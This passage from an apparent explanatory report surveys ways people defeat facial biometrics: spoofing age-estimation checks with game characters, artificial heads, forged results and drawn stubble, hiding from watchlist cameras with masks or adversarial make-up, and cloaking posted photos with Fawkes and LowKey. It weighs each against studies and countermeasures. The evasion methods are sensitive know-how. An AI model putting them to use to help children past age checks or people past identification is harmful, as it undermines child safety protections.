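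Players soon found that the video did not have to show their own faces. PetaPixel's *People Are Using a Video Game Photo Mode* describes how they pointed their phones at a screen showing the bearded hero of a new game. The game let them change his expression when the check asked for a different one. Tom Warren, a journalist at The Verge, passed the checks at Discord and Reddit this way and wrote that each took seconds.

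This was an ordinary presentation attack. The movement prompts tested only whether the face on camera could move as instructed during the check. A player can make a game character's face do that with a controller, so passing did not show that the face belonged to the person holding the phone, that it was alive, or even that it was human.

A different check might have detected the screen. The trick reportedly failed on Bluesky, a social network that used Yoti, which would fit with the wide variation that American government tests found among liveness products. However, PetaPixel does not report how many people tried it there or how often attempts on Discord and Reddit failed. Warren is an adult, whom the law did not mean to exclude, but his success showed that the check would have accepted the same face from a child.

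### Discord's plan for the whole world

In February 2026, Discord announced that it would apply its settings for teenagers to users worldwide unless it had reason to think they were adults. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), an American digital rights group that opposes compulsory age checks, Discord would first infer ages from how long an account had existed, the user's device and activity, and wider patterns on the platform. It expected to identify most adults this way. Everyone else would have to scan their face or upload an identity document to lift the restrictions.

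Within days, somebody released a program that shows the age check a computer-generated man's head, which the user can move. 404 Media's *Free Tool Says it Can Bypass Discord's Age Verification Check* reports the creator's claim that it got past Discord's check, but gives no success rate. The claim is plausible because the head serves the same purpose as the game character, and because children had earlier told 404 Media that they passed k-ID's check in another game with pictures of Donald Trump and of a video game villain. If the children were right, the check in that game could be fooled without any movement.

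A separate claim that month was that users could skip the face scan by sending forged result data, which the service would accept as evidence that a scan had taken place. This claim is much less well documented than the one about the head, and it is safer to treat it as a possible weakness than as a proven bypass. The forged data would target a different part of the system, so a better detector of screens and computer graphics might stop the artificial head but would not stop this method, because no image would reach the detector.

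On 24 February, Discord postponed the worldwide launch from March to the second half of 2026 and said that suppliers of facial age estimation must now run the whole process on the user's device. Persona, an early partner that had handled some British users, "did not meet that bar".

### Private for the user, unverifiable for the server

Discord had good reason to keep faces off its servers. In 2025, attackers had broken into a customer support system that Discord used, run by an outside company, and obtained about 70,000 users' identity documents, selfies and other sensitive data. If a phone estimates its user's age and sends only the result, no company holds a collection of faces that attackers could steal.

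But the server then has to trust a message that the user is old enough, sent from a device that the user controls. It cannot check the picture for signs of a screen or an artificial head, or repeat the estimate with a better model. Some of the Android kits that Wang and colleagues examined had the same weakness.

Phones have performed face checks on their own for years without this problem, because an owner wants the phone to stay locked to strangers and has no reason to tamper with the check. When the phone is checking the owner's age, however, the owner may want it to give a wrong result.

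Encrypting the result does not stop such a user, since his own phone does the encrypting. To stop someone from resending an old result, the server can send a fresh random number with each request and require the reply to include it, but a program that can forge a reply can also include the number. Device attestation is a stronger defence, but it does not prove that the picture is genuine. Many people also use Discord in a web browser, where a service has less evidence to check.

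Sending the picture to a server would allow a second inspection, although an attacker could still replace the camera feed, as in the Shanghai tax fraud. It would also bring back the privacy problem, because users cannot check whether suppliers delete pictures immediately, even if they promise to. EFF complains that the platforms' software is closed and independent audits are limited. The same complaint applies to on-device checks, since few users can confirm what an app sends.

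So a supplier that fails Discord's new privacy requirement might be harder to fool, if it uses the pictures it receives to look for forgeries. Discord avoids this conflict between privacy and detecting forgeries when it infers age from account activity, because that information is already on its servers and a new user cannot easily fake years of ordinary use. But this requires the company to analyse everyone's behaviour, including that of people who never visit a restricted page, and EFF objects to that as well.

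### What children told a survey

Most children who get past an age check use something simpler than the game characters and artificial heads that make the news. In 2026, Internet Matters, a British online child safety organisation, published a survey of 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents. According to Biometric Update's *Basic visual manipulations can fool some FAE, but there’s a solution*, 46% of the children thought age checks were easy to bypass and 32% had bypassed one.

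The 32% covers several ways of getting around age checks, so it is not a failure rate for facial age estimation. Sims reports in *Kids are using fake mustaches, VPNs, and their parents' accounts* that the most common method was entering a false date of birth. Others included borrowing an adult's device or account, using somebody else's identity document, and connecting through a VPN, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Fewer children used a picture of another face to pass a scan. About one parent in six helped, mostly because they trusted the child and knew the service.

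A false birthday works only where a service asks for a date of birth and doesn't verify it, so much of the bypassing in the survey involved services with no real age check. The survey also relies on what children admitted, and it counts a child who bypassed a check once the same as one who does it every week.

Most children (89%) called facial age estimation easy, meaning easy to complete rather than easy to cheat. Nearly as many (88%) said the same about uploading an official document.

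The drawn moustache, the survey's best-known detail, comes from one parent, who caught a 12-year-old painting it on. The software then estimated the child's age as 15. That would get a child past a minimum age of 13, but it is ten years below the usual challenge age for an adult site. Press reports of other children with false moustaches are also individual stories. None of these accounts shows how often the trick fails, or whether the same child would have passed without the moustache.

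### Stubble, lipstick and seven models

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos tested such changes systematically in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (2026). They used software to draw beard stubble, a moustache, eye make-up or lipstick on photographs of children from three widely used research collections, then ran the originals and the altered copies through seven openly published models. They set the age limit at 13, the minimum on services such as Instagram and Facebook, and added no safety margin.

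Their main measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = children judged under 13 before the change but 13 or over after it / children judged under 13 before the change

The table averages results over all seven models and three collections. Its last column comes from a further test, in which an image generator added more realistic versions of the same features.

| Change | Flip rate, simple drawing | Average change in estimated age | Flip rate, realistic version |
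|---|---|---|---|
| Beard stubble | 20.8% | +2.9 years | 36.3% |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | +1.6 years | 8.8% |
| Eye make-up | 4.8% | −0.2 years | 9.8% |
| Moustache | 2.5% | +0.1 years | 15.7% |

The drawn moustache, which had attracted the headlines, was the least effective of the four. One model, MiVOLO, judged children slightly younger with it in two of the three collections. Stubble was far more effective, probably because models learn from their training pictures to associate beards with adulthood, which a child can exploit by drawing one on.

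Averages hide large differences between models here too. With stubble, MiVOLO's flip rate reached 61.4% in one collection, while LLaVA-1.6, a general-purpose model, had a rate of 0.2% in another. Girls' results flipped somewhat more often than boys' for all four changes. Stubble flipped 24% of the results for Indian children and 13.9% for East Asian children.

The flip rate leaves out the roughly 12% of children's photographs that the models judged to show someone aged 13 or over before any change was made. Some of these judgements may have been correct, because one collection groups ages 8 to 13 together and so includes 13-year-olds.

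The study's conditions were far from those of a real age check. Nobody wore make-up or drew on their face, so the tests do not show how marker pen on a real face would look under a bedroom lamp. The models were tested without a liveness check or any account information, and Sarridis and colleagues say they do not know whether the errors would persist in a system that combines several signals. The effect of an error also depends on the age limit. Adding three years to an estimate can easily put a 12-year-old over a limit of 13, but would rarely put a 14-year-old over a challenge age of 25.

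The proposed remedy requires fairly little training. It leaves the models unchanged and adds a small classifier trained on the features they extract, with a few altered pictures among the training examples. The best method automatically sorts the training pictures into groups and gives more weight to groups that contradict a shortcut, such as children with beards. When altered pictures made up only 1% of the under-age examples, this method reduced MiVOLO's flip rate for stubble to 3.7%, compared with 34.3% for ordinary training on the same pictures.

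That is a large improvement, but the classifier was tested on the same four kinds of drawing it was trained on. Detectors of morphed passport photographs do well on familiar kinds of forgery but much worse on new ones, so a supplier should test the classifier on changes absent from the training set, such as wrinkles or grey hair, before relying on the result. Sarridis and colleagues recommend keeping facial age estimation as one part of a wider check.

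### Britain's list and Australia's limit

In January 2025 the British regulator, Ofcom, listed facial age estimation among the methods that can be "highly effective" under the Online Safety Act, along with matching a face to an identity document, checks through banks, credit cards and mobile phone operators, digital identity services, and estimates based on an email address. According to Rijo, it ruled that asking users to state their own age does not qualify. Giving a false birthday, the most common method among the children in the Internet Matters survey, would therefore not work on services that have to follow the rule.

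Ofcom approved methods that can work, not every product that uses them. Six months later, the game character passed checks at two large services that used one of the approved methods.

Ofcom acknowledged in a later consultation that current techniques separate adults from under-18s reasonably well, but that far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old. Australia's ban on social media for under-16s depends on that second distinction. A seven-year margin above a limit of 16 would send everyone from 16 to 22 to another check, and many of the youngest have no credit card or driving licence. With little or no margin, errors of two or three years would let in many 14-year-olds and shut out many 17-year-olds, even if nobody tried to fool the system.

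Sims reports that VPN downloads rose sharply after Britain began enforcing its rules and Australia introduced its ban. Many of the new users may have been adults protecting their privacy. If a service checks ages only where the law requires it, a VPN user may never have to show their face, however good the service's age estimation is.

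## Covered faces in public places

Police forces and some shops use cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people or suspected thieves, who have good reason not to cooperate. Unlike a teenager at an online age check, who has to show the camera a face of some kind to get into the site, someone walking past a street camera doesn't need anything from it and can cover their face.

### Why a failed match is enough

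A person escapes a watchlist camera if the detector misses the face, the recognition model cannot make a usable template from it, or the match score stays below the threshold. The operator usually learns nothing from the failure, because the system gives no alert, just as it gives none for someone who is not on the list.

The geometry of templates also favours hiding. Let *a* be the template of a man on the watchlist, scaled to length 1, and suppose that a scarf over his face changes the template from the camera to

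w × a + √(1 − w²) × u

Here *u* is a template of length 1 at right angles to *a*, and *w* measures how much of his own face still comes through. His similarity to the watchlist picture equals *w*. At an illustrative threshold of 0.4, he avoids a match whenever *w* is below 0.4, whatever the direction of *u*.

To pass as a particular woman, he would need *u* to point towards her template. If *w* is 0.3 and her face is unrelated to his, the similarity between *u* and her template has to be at least 0.42. In templates of 512 numbers, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 1/√512, or 0.04, to any given face. Real templates are less evenly spread than random ones, but a scarf is still very unlikely to make the system match him to her by chance.

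As with the forehead patch, the operator benefits from having many frames of the same person. But a mask hides the same part of the face in every frame, so the failures tend to occur together and the extra frames help less than they would if each frame were independent. With independent frames, a man who stayed in view for 60 frames would go unrecognized in all of them only about 5% of the time, even if the covering defeated the software in 95% of frames.

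### Masks drawn on six million photographs

In 2020, millions of people began covering their faces because of the pandemic rather than to evade facial recognition. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) measured how masks affected 89 algorithms that developers had sent to NIST before the pandemic. The study used 6.2 million photographs of a million people, taken from immigration applications and American border crossings. Software added masks to the border photographs but not to the application photographs, to simulate comparing a masked traveller with an ordinary passport photograph.

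NIST set each algorithm's false match rate at 1 in 100,000. The most accurate algorithms then failed to match about 0.3% of bare faces and about 5% of faces in the largest masks, which hid about 70% of the face. Many others had much higher error rates on masked faces, and some that missed fewer than 1% of bare faces missed between 20% and 50% of masked ones. In slides that NIST (2020) presented that autumn, one algorithm's failure rate rose from 1% without masks to 43% with them.

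Masks caused more misses when they covered more of the nose. For the median algorithm, a mask worn below the nose multiplied the miss rate by about 10, one in the usual position by 25, and one reaching almost to the eyes by 36. Wide masks caused about twice as many misses as rounder, N95-type masks. Most algorithms also did worse with black masks than with light blue ones, and Ngan and colleagues could not explain why. The cause cannot be the effect of a dark mask on a camera's exposure, because the masks were never in front of a camera.

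False matches became slightly rarer in most cases, usually by less than half. This fits the geometry described above, in which covering a face makes it match its owner less closely without making it match anyone else more closely.

### How far the software recovered

Developers adapted quickly. Four months later, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added 65 newer algorithms. The median miss rate on masked faces had fallen by about a quarter, and a few developers had cut theirs to a tenth of its earlier level. Some algorithms that did well on bare faces still missed 10% to 40% of masked ones.

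The newest figures in the table come from Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a supplier's summary of NIST's ongoing test as of December 2023.

| Date of results | Algorithms | Best miss rate, bare faces | Best miss rate, masked faces | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 89 | 0.3% | About 5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| November 2020 | 152 | 0.3–0.5% | 2.4–5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 263 | 0.13% | 0.60% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

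Neurotechnology ranked third on masked faces and had an obvious reason to publicise the test. The table's rows are not strictly comparable, because the false match rate the company reports is ten times stricter than NIST's in 2020 and the mix of masks may differ. If the stricter rate is right, the software has improved even more than the table suggests. A mask still raised the best miss rate four- to fivefold, but only to about 1 in 170 comparisons.

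In the second study, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same threshold when both pictures showed a masked face, presumably because two masks look alike. Suppose a shop's watchlist has 1,000 pictures of suspected thieves, all masked, and its software has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 on bare faces. If the pictures and customers were all unmasked, the software would return a false candidate for one in 100 customers. With masks on both, it could return one for every ten customers, or even one for each. Two algorithms avoided the problem, and Ngan and colleagues suggest detecting the mask first and then comparing only the area around the eyes.

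NIST's mask studies tested only one-to-one comparisons, with cooperative travellers who mostly looked at the camera, so applying the results to street cameras stretches the evidence. A man who keeps his head down under a street camera adds a bad angle and poor light to the mask, and the studies give no error rate for that combination. They do show that a mask alone is now weak protection against the best software if the wearer faces the camera.

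### Home buyers with a reason to hide

In November 2020, an eight-second video from Jinan, in eastern China, showed a man visiting a property sales office in a motorcycle helmet. According to China Daily's *Information collection use to get tightened oversight*, the subtitles said he was protecting his personal information. Several news outlets reported the visit as genuine, but TechNode's *Face recognition is creeping Chinese netizens out* (2020) calls the video staged, without explaining how anyone found out. The China Project's *Viral video of man evading facial recognition leads to surveillance bans* (2020) adds that an estate agent had shared the clip. Agents were losing money because of the facial recognition cameras in sales offices, so an agent might well have wanted to publicise the cameras.

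Property developers in China did use facial recognition cameras in their sales offices. CGTN's *China's home buyers find their moment of facial recognition reckoning* (2020) explains that developers sold flats through these offices and also paid outside brokers a commission for each new client. A buyer who had already visited the office did not count as new, but some brokers secretly offered such buyers a discount to register as new clients anyway. To catch this, the developers stored a picture of every visitor's face and compared later visitors with the stored pictures. If they found a match, the broker could lose the commission and the buyer the discount.

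In Du (2020), *Property sales offices in Nanjing ordered to remove facial recognition systems*, an agent gives the example of a flat priced at 2.4 million yuan, on which a buyer might get 10% off directly from the developer but 20% to 30% off through an agent. Being recognised could cost that buyer 240,000 to 480,000 yuan (roughly US$36,000 to US$73,000).

Unlike phone owners and bank customers, these buyers did not want the software to recognise them, and the system worked only as long as they were unaware of it. Reporters from the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily found hardly any notices about the cameras in sales offices. The system secretly enrolled a visitor's face on one visit and compared it on a later one, so a visitor who knew about the cameras could defeat it by covering his face on either visit. A developer who chose the software for its accuracy on cooperative people would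 have learned little about how it would perform once customers knew what a match would cost them.

It is unclear how many buyers hid their faces. Sixth Tone's *Real Estate Firms Secretly Collecting Client Data Via Facial Recognition* describes customers going to "great and creative lengths", but its only example is the man in Jinan. His case is good evidence that buyers had a reason to hide their faces, but not that many of them did.

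Besides money, the objections concerned how long the face pictures were kept and how they were used. A salesperson in Shanghai told Sixth Tone that his office kept them permanently. The chief executive of a software company that supplied more than 6,000 agencies reportedly said that the agencies could link a face to a profile of the buyer's preferences. An employee of a large developer insisted to CGTN that the only purpose was to settle disputes with brokers. Both accounts may be true, since a system installed to settle disputes can also be used to profile buyers.

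Nanjing responded to the video within weeks by ordering developers to remove the cameras, although several offices told Du that theirs were still running. A lawyer there advised buyers to wear masks and sunglasses in the meantime. Xuzhou also banned the systems in property sales, and Tianjin restricted companies' collection of biometric data. Feng's *Increasing use of facial recognition technology in China faces backlash* reports that Ningbo later fined three developers 250,000 yuan each, about what one recognised buyer in the Nanjing example might have lost. National rules in force since June 2025 allow face recognition equipment in public places only where public security requires it, and only with a clear sign.

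### Make-up and patterned clothing

Helmets are uncomfortable and conspicuous, so designers have tried to defeat recognition while covering less of the face. The best-known attempt, CV Dazzle, began in 2010 as a student project by the artist Adam Harvey. It used blocks of light and dark make-up, and hair hanging across the face, to stop the detector from finding a face.

Harvey designed these looks against the Viola–Jones detector, a method from 2001 that compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles in a picture. One useful comparison is

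difference = average brightness of the cheeks − average brightness of the eyes

On an ordinary face, the cheeks might have an average brightness of 140 and the eyes 80, a difference of 60. If the detector requires a difference of at least 30, dark paint that lowers the cheeks to 90 reduces the difference to 10, and the comparison fails. The real detector combines many such comparisons in stages and discards a region as soon as it fails a stage, so a few well-placed blocks of paint could hide a face.

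Modern detectors are neural networks trained on many varied faces and do not depend on a short list of fixed comparisons. Harvey himself has said that the original looks work only against the older method, so wearing them today mainly makes a person more noticeable to passers-by.

Make-up computed for a particular face has done better in the laboratory, on the same principle as the printed glasses and patches. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) had 20 people walk along a corridor past two cameras. The recogniser identified them in 47.57% of frames without make-up, in 33.73% with make-up in random places as a control, and in 1.22% with the computed make-up, which used ordinary colours. But the researchers attacked only one recognition model of that time, so the result does little to predict how a current commercial watchlist would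 perform.

Clothing designed to evade cameras usually targets person detectors, which draw a box around each human figure but do not identify anyone. In *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues printed a pattern that hid its wearer from a person detector in 57% of video frames. A fashion company has since sold knitwear based on the same principle. Such clothing does not hide the wearer's face from a watchlist camera that searches directly for faces.

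NIST's mask studies used plain colours and left out patterned masks, including those "advertised to thwart face recognition". Ngan and colleagues thought a pattern might make software locate facial features incorrectly. They also reported a suggestion that someone who always wears the same patterned mask becomes easier to identify.

Stories about such products spread more easily than tests of them. One widely shared clip showed people in round white masks, supposedly worn to avoid surveillance. In *Video shows music promo masks, not bid to block surveillance cameras*, McManagan (2025) traced the clip to a Ukrainian rapper's advertising campaign.

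### Protests and the power to uncover a face

Protesters in Hong Kong covered their faces in large numbers in 2019 with masks, goggles and helmets. They also held umbrellas up to cameras and shone lasers at them. In August, a crowd cut down newly installed "smart" lampposts, which the government said contained no face recognition. Masks and goggles also protected people from tear gas, and many protesters feared that an employer or a political opponent would recognise them. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the face covering was meant to defeat facial recognition software.

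The government banned face coverings at public gatherings that October under colonial-era emergency powers. Offenders faced up to a year in prison. The regulation also let police stop anyone in a public place and tell them to uncover their face for identification. Refusing carried up to six months in prison. A court struck the ban down in November 2019, but Hong Kong's highest court upheld it in December 2020. By then the government had made masks compulsory in public because of the pandemic.

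Laws against covering the face in public are often older than facial recognition cameras. Germany has banned disguises at demonstrations since 1985. In England and Wales, the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 lets police order people to remove items worn mainly to conceal their identity. Police can use this power only in an area where an officer of at least inspector's rank has authorised it because he expects offences there. The presence of a facial recognition camera does not by itself allow them to use it. In February 2025, the British government proposed making it an offence to conceal one's identity at a protest in an area that police have designated, with defences for health, religion and work.

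Even without these powers, covering the face can lead to a police stop and a fine. In January 2019, during a trial of live face recognition in Romford, east London, a man pulled his top over his chin and mouth as he approached the cameras. This made him harder for the software to recognise, but it also drew the attention of officers, who stopped him, photographed him and, after an argument, fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour.

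It is hard to tell from arrest figures whether making people uncover their faces leads to more correct matches, because the figures leave out wanted people who walked past unrecognised. A better test would be to send volunteers from a known list past the cameras, with and without coverings, and count the alerts. If the best software now handles masks as well in the street as it does in NIST's pictures, ordering people to remove them would help the police little, but helmets and lowered heads would still make recognition harder.

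## Altered photographs posted to defeat face search

A mask protects its wearer only while it is on. One picture of a person's bare face from a doorbell camera or a stranger's phone may be enough to identify them if the searcher has a named picture to compare it with. Many people have posted named pictures of themselves, and some have tried altering those pictures instead of covering their faces.

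Face search services collect their reference pictures by scraping (automatically copying) them from websites. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) cites Clearview AI, a private company that had collected more than 3 billion online photographs and could recognise millions of people without their knowledge or consent. A developer could enrol the Chinese home buyers only after they walked into a sales office, but scraping enrols people who have never used the system or stood in front of its cameras. Any of those people may have a reason to make the system fail.

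People who alter their photographs to defeat face search can change only the pictures they post, not the picture a searcher later submits, which may come from a stalker, a shop's camera or the police. Their friends must also still recognise them in the altered pictures. They try to evade recognition by putting misleading pictures into the data that the searcher collects, which is a form of poisoning.

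### How Fawkes alters a picture

The Fawkes program changes a photograph's pixels slightly so that its template moves far from the owner's real one. It first looks through a public collection of faces for a person whose template is very unlike the user's. It then pairs each of the user's photographs, *x*, with a photograph of that person, *y*, and searches for the change *δ* that makes this distance as small as possible:

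|e(x + δ) − e(y)|

Here e is the template that a recognition model computes from a picture. The program also sets a fixed limit on how much the altered picture can visibly differ from the original. People still recognize the user in the altered picture, but the model computes a template close to the stranger's.

Suppose the user's real template is (1, 2, 2), and the program alters her posted pictures until their template is (2, −2, 1). When a street camera films her, her face scores 0 against her posted pictures. If the database also contains someone whose template is (2, 1, 2), her face scores 0.89 against that person, and the search returns the wrong name. With a strict threshold, the search would more often return no name, which would be fairer to the other person.

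The method works better when the database holds more people, because someone else in it is then more likely to be a closer match for the user's real face than her altered pictures are. In one test by Shan and colleagues, the success rate rose from 68% with two people in the model to over 99% with more than six.

In the original tests, evasion always succeeded when the user and the searcher had the same model. When their models differed, it succeeded at least 95% of the time if the researchers computed the changes on models they had trained to resist small alterations. They also uploaded 50 altered photographs of one co-author to commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, then submitted 32 unaltered ones. None of the services recognised the co-author in any of them. But all the photographs showed the same person, and even 32 independent failures would be compatible with a true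 recognition rate of up to 9%.

The protection's success rate fell below 39% when unaltered photographs made up more than 15% of the user's pictures in the searcher's collection. Few people can keep the share that low, because friends, employers and newspapers post pictures too. The researchers proposed a second account under another name, with pictures altered to have templates like the user's real one. The searcher's model would then connect her face with two names. This kept the success rate above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of her pictures were unaltered, but the test assumed that she knew which model the searcher used.

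In January 2021, Cherepanova and colleagues released a similar tool called LowKey, with a web page where people could alter their pictures. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026), a re-evaluation of such methods, credits LowKey with two practices that later researchers dropped. LowKey accounted for face detection and alignment when computing the changes. Cherepanova and colleagues also tested it by searching a gallery of other photographs of the same people and checking whether the right person came first or among the first 50 results.

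### The user has to move first

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that no tool of this kind could give lasting protection. Once a company has copied an altered picture, the user cannot change the alteration, but the company can still change its model. The alteration therefore has to defeat every model the company tries on the picture for as long as the user looks much the same. That can be a long time, because a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30.

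A person who posts an altered photograph has to choose the alteration before the face search company chooses its model, and because the company keeps that model private, she never learns whether the alteration worked. Someone who wears printed eyeglass frames to fool a door camera is in a better position, because the operator has to choose a model before the wearer arrives, so the wearer can adapt the pattern to it.

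Shan and colleagues had expected their methods to evolve and keep pace with better recognition. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that no such race can take place, because a better alteration protects only the pictures that people post afterward. If the company finds a model that resists last year's alterations, it can keep using last year's pictures and ignore the new ones.

### Retraining the model or waiting for a better one

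To test this argument, the researchers used more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. They treated 20 of the celebrities, one at a time, as the user. Each time, they altered 70% of that person's pictures to represent posted photos and searched with the other 30%. Against an ordinary recognition model, LowKey and two versions of Fawkes raised the error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%.

A company that wants to train a resistant model needs altered pictures of people whose names it knows. It can make these itself, because anyone can run the tools on any photograph. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran them on pictures of half of the celebrities and trained a model to give similar templates to altered and unaltered pictures of the same person. The model's error rate was then no higher for people who used the tools than for anyone else.

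The researchers also trained a detector that found 99.8% of altered pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were altered. A company could use such a detector to discard altered pictures, and the police might take an interest in people who had tried to hide. A tool that altered each user's pictures in a different, secret way might prevent others from training a detector, but the researchers knew of no such design.

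A company can also do nothing and wait for recognition to improve. The table shows how well the tools worked against models whose developers had not tried to resist them.

| Tool | Released | Worked against | Failed against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 | July 2020 | The model used to compute its alterations | Every other model tested |
| Fawkes 1.0 | April 2021 | The model used to compute its alterations, and established models such as FaceNet and ArcFace | MagFace, and a version of CLIP adapted to faces |
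| LowKey | January 2021 | All the established face recognition models, and MagFace | The version of CLIP adapted to faces |

MagFace is a face recognition model from March 2021, and CLIP is a general-purpose image model that OpenAI released in January 2021. The result for Fawkes 0.3 is much worse than the original paper suggests, but the two teams tested differently. Shan and colleagues mostly trained a classifier on the altered pictures, while Radiya-Dixit and colleagues looked for the stored template nearest to the new one, which is closer to how a large face search works.

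People had downloaded Fawkes 0.3 half a million times by April 2021, and updating to version 1.0 could not change the pictures they had already posted. One model failed to identify the user every time when all their pictures carried the newer alteration, but only 6% of the time when half carried the older one. A single unaltered picture also weakened the protection considerably. That makes sense if the search returns the closest picture, because one good match is enough to identify the user, however many altered pictures they have posted.

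The evidence that waiting for better models defeats LowKey is fairly weak. The only model that defeated it was a version of CLIP that the researchers had adapted themselves, and they knew of no other face recognition system built on CLIP. The test also searched clean pictures of 530 celebrities, which is easier than searching the whole web. But it counted only the first name returned, whereas a police officer could look through 50. The retraining result is stronger because it worked against both tools and doesn't depend on future progress.

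A company can resist the alterations without making the search less accurate on ordinary pictures by running its most accurate model first and using the resistant one only when the match is poor. In the tests, this combination was at least as accurate on ordinary pictures as MagFace alone, and fewer than 2% of them needed both models.

Even a perfect alteration would come too late for most people, because a company can search photographs from before the first tools appeared. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore call for laws to restrict face search. People with no photographs online have more to gain from altering new ones, but only if their friends and employers also alter the photographs they post of them.

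### Whole photographs and aligned faces

Researchers nevertheless kept developing new alterations, some disguised as make-up, and reported success rates above 90% against models they could not inspect. Parlayıcı and colleagues examined how 13 such methods, published between 2021 and 2026, were tested. Most evaluations either shrank the whole photograph to the size the recognition network requires or cropped it to the box drawn by a face detector. Deployed systems also rotate and resize the face to align it. Only one evaluation, from 2021, detected and aligned faces this way.

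Parlayıcı and colleagues tested the same altered files as whole photographs and as aligned faces. A standard attack called MI-FGSM, which allows the same amount of change everywhere in the picture, evaded recognition 54.8% of the time with whole photographs but only 24.4% with aligned faces, a relative drop of 56%. The evasion rate of their own attack, which allows more change in some places than in others, fell from 92.9% to 86.0%, a relative drop of 7%.

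Most of the loss came from resizing. Cropping explained little of it, even though it removes some of the altered pixels. The whole photographs were 256 pixels wide and the network's input was 112, so each input pixel covered about 2.3 pixels of the original. The aligned crop was only about 199 pixels wide, so each input pixel covered about 1.8.

A simplified example shows why that matters. Suppose software shrinks a row of pixels by keeping every second one, and an attack brightens four pixels in the row by 3, 0, 3 and 0. The network receives two pixels, both brightened by 3. If the crop starts one pixel later, the network receives only unaltered pixels. Real software blends neighbouring pixels, but resizing still degrades fine patterns. When the researchers moved the sampling positions by half an input pixel, the standard attack's success rate fell by 55.5 percentage points on one model.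 Their own attack, which makes smoother changes, lost at most 3.5 points on any model.

The figure of 56% is less general than it looks. It fell to 36% when the researchers corrected how the models used to compute the attack had processed their pictures. In a separate run, the loss ranged from 82% for the faintest alterations to 5% for the strongest. A success rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so a change in it can be a poor measure of what the processing does. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore also compare similarities directly:

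shift = similarity with whole photographs − similarity with aligned faces

Each similarity is between an altered picture and its own original. A negative shift means the altered picture stays closer to its owner in a deployed system than one would expect from the usual test. The formula contains no threshold, so a badly chosen one cannot distort the result. Over the same range of alterations, the size of the shift varied by a factor of only 1.34, while the difference in success rates varied by a factor of 8.2.

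The problem was worse with newer recognition models. The standard attack's average shift was −0.109 on the four models researchers usually use in these tests and −0.239 on three newer ones. On the newer models, the attack's success rate fell from 40.9% with whole photographs to 1.9% with aligned faces.

A test on Face++, which aligns faces itself, supports this explanation. With 99 photographs, the standard attack scored 72.0% in the usual laboratory test, 13.0% in the laboratory test with aligned faces, and 13.1% on Face++. The small sample leaves a margin of several points either way, which is too little to explain the gap between 72.0% and 13.1%.

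The usual test, which uses whole photographs, can also rank a method too low. TIP-IM, the method whose evaluation included alignment, originally computed its changes on aligned faces. In the re-evaluation, it scored 17.8% with whole photographs and 42.9% with aligned ones.

### The same four thresholds

Ten of the 13 methods used the same four thresholds, one for each of the usual recognition models. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced the thresholds to code released in 2021 and found the same values, to six decimal places, in the code of seven later projects. None of the papers explains where the thresholds came from.

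The thresholds were meant to give a false match rate of 1%. They gave 0.8% to 2.0% on aligned faces, but 2.3% to 5.4% on whole photographs. Whole photographs of two strangers may have similar backgrounds and framing, which makes their templates more alike, so whole photographs need a higher threshold.

For one model, the copied threshold was 0.302, but the correct threshold for whole photographs was 0.402. With the copied threshold, an altered picture that scores 0.35 against its owner is counted as recognised, when it should be counted as a successful evasion. A picture altered to impersonate somebody that scores 0.35 against that person is counted as a success, when it should be counted as a failure. On whole photographs, the error therefore makes evasion look less successful than it was and impersonation look more successful.

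The copied thresholds made the alignment problem look smaller than it was. With them, the standard attack's evasion rate appeared to fall by 19.3 percentage points when the researchers switched to aligned faces, compared with 30.5 points at the correct thresholds.

In Parlayıcı and colleagues' own runs, correcting the thresholds roughly halved the success rates of two published impersonation methods, from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%. The published rate for the second method was 75.79%. The researchers could not explain most of the gap between that figure and their own, so their result does not show what the published figure should have been.

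A false match rate of 1%, even if correct, is far too high for a large face search. With 3 billion pictures, each search would return about 30 million false candidates. A real service has to set a much stricter threshold or show only the best matches. A stricter threshold makes evasion easier, but if the service ranks its results, whether an altered picture appears also depends on how many pictures of strangers score higher. Parlayıcı and colleagues mainly compared each altered picture with its own original, and in a further test with up to nine other photographs of the same person. Their results do not show how altered pictures would fare in a search of a large gallery, so the 13.1% on Face++ is not an estimate of anyone's chance of escaping a service like Clearview AI.

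### Computing the change on the aligned face

As a remedy, Parlayıcı and colleagues propose including alignment in the calculation, as LowKey did in 2021. In each round, before computing the template, their program sometimes aligns and crops the altered picture and sometimes shrinks the whole photograph, so that the result works in both cases. It also moves the landmarks slightly at random, much as Sharif and colleagues moved their eyeglass frames.

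The table shows the share of altered pictures that evaded recognition after alignment, both before and after this change. The Amazon figures use the service's default threshold of 80.

| Recogniser | Standard attack, before | Standard attack, after | Researchers' own attack, before | Researchers' own attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four usual models | 24.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 98.2% |
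| Newer model, ResNet-50 | 0.6% | 38.6% | 25.8% | 81.6% |
| Newer model, MobileFaceNet | 5.9% | 62.2% | 73.1% | 97.5% |
| Newer model, ResNet-100 | 0.7% | 42.0% | 20.5% | 78.4% |
| Face++ | 13.1% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 88.9% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 8.0% | 54.0% | 18.0% | 74.0% |

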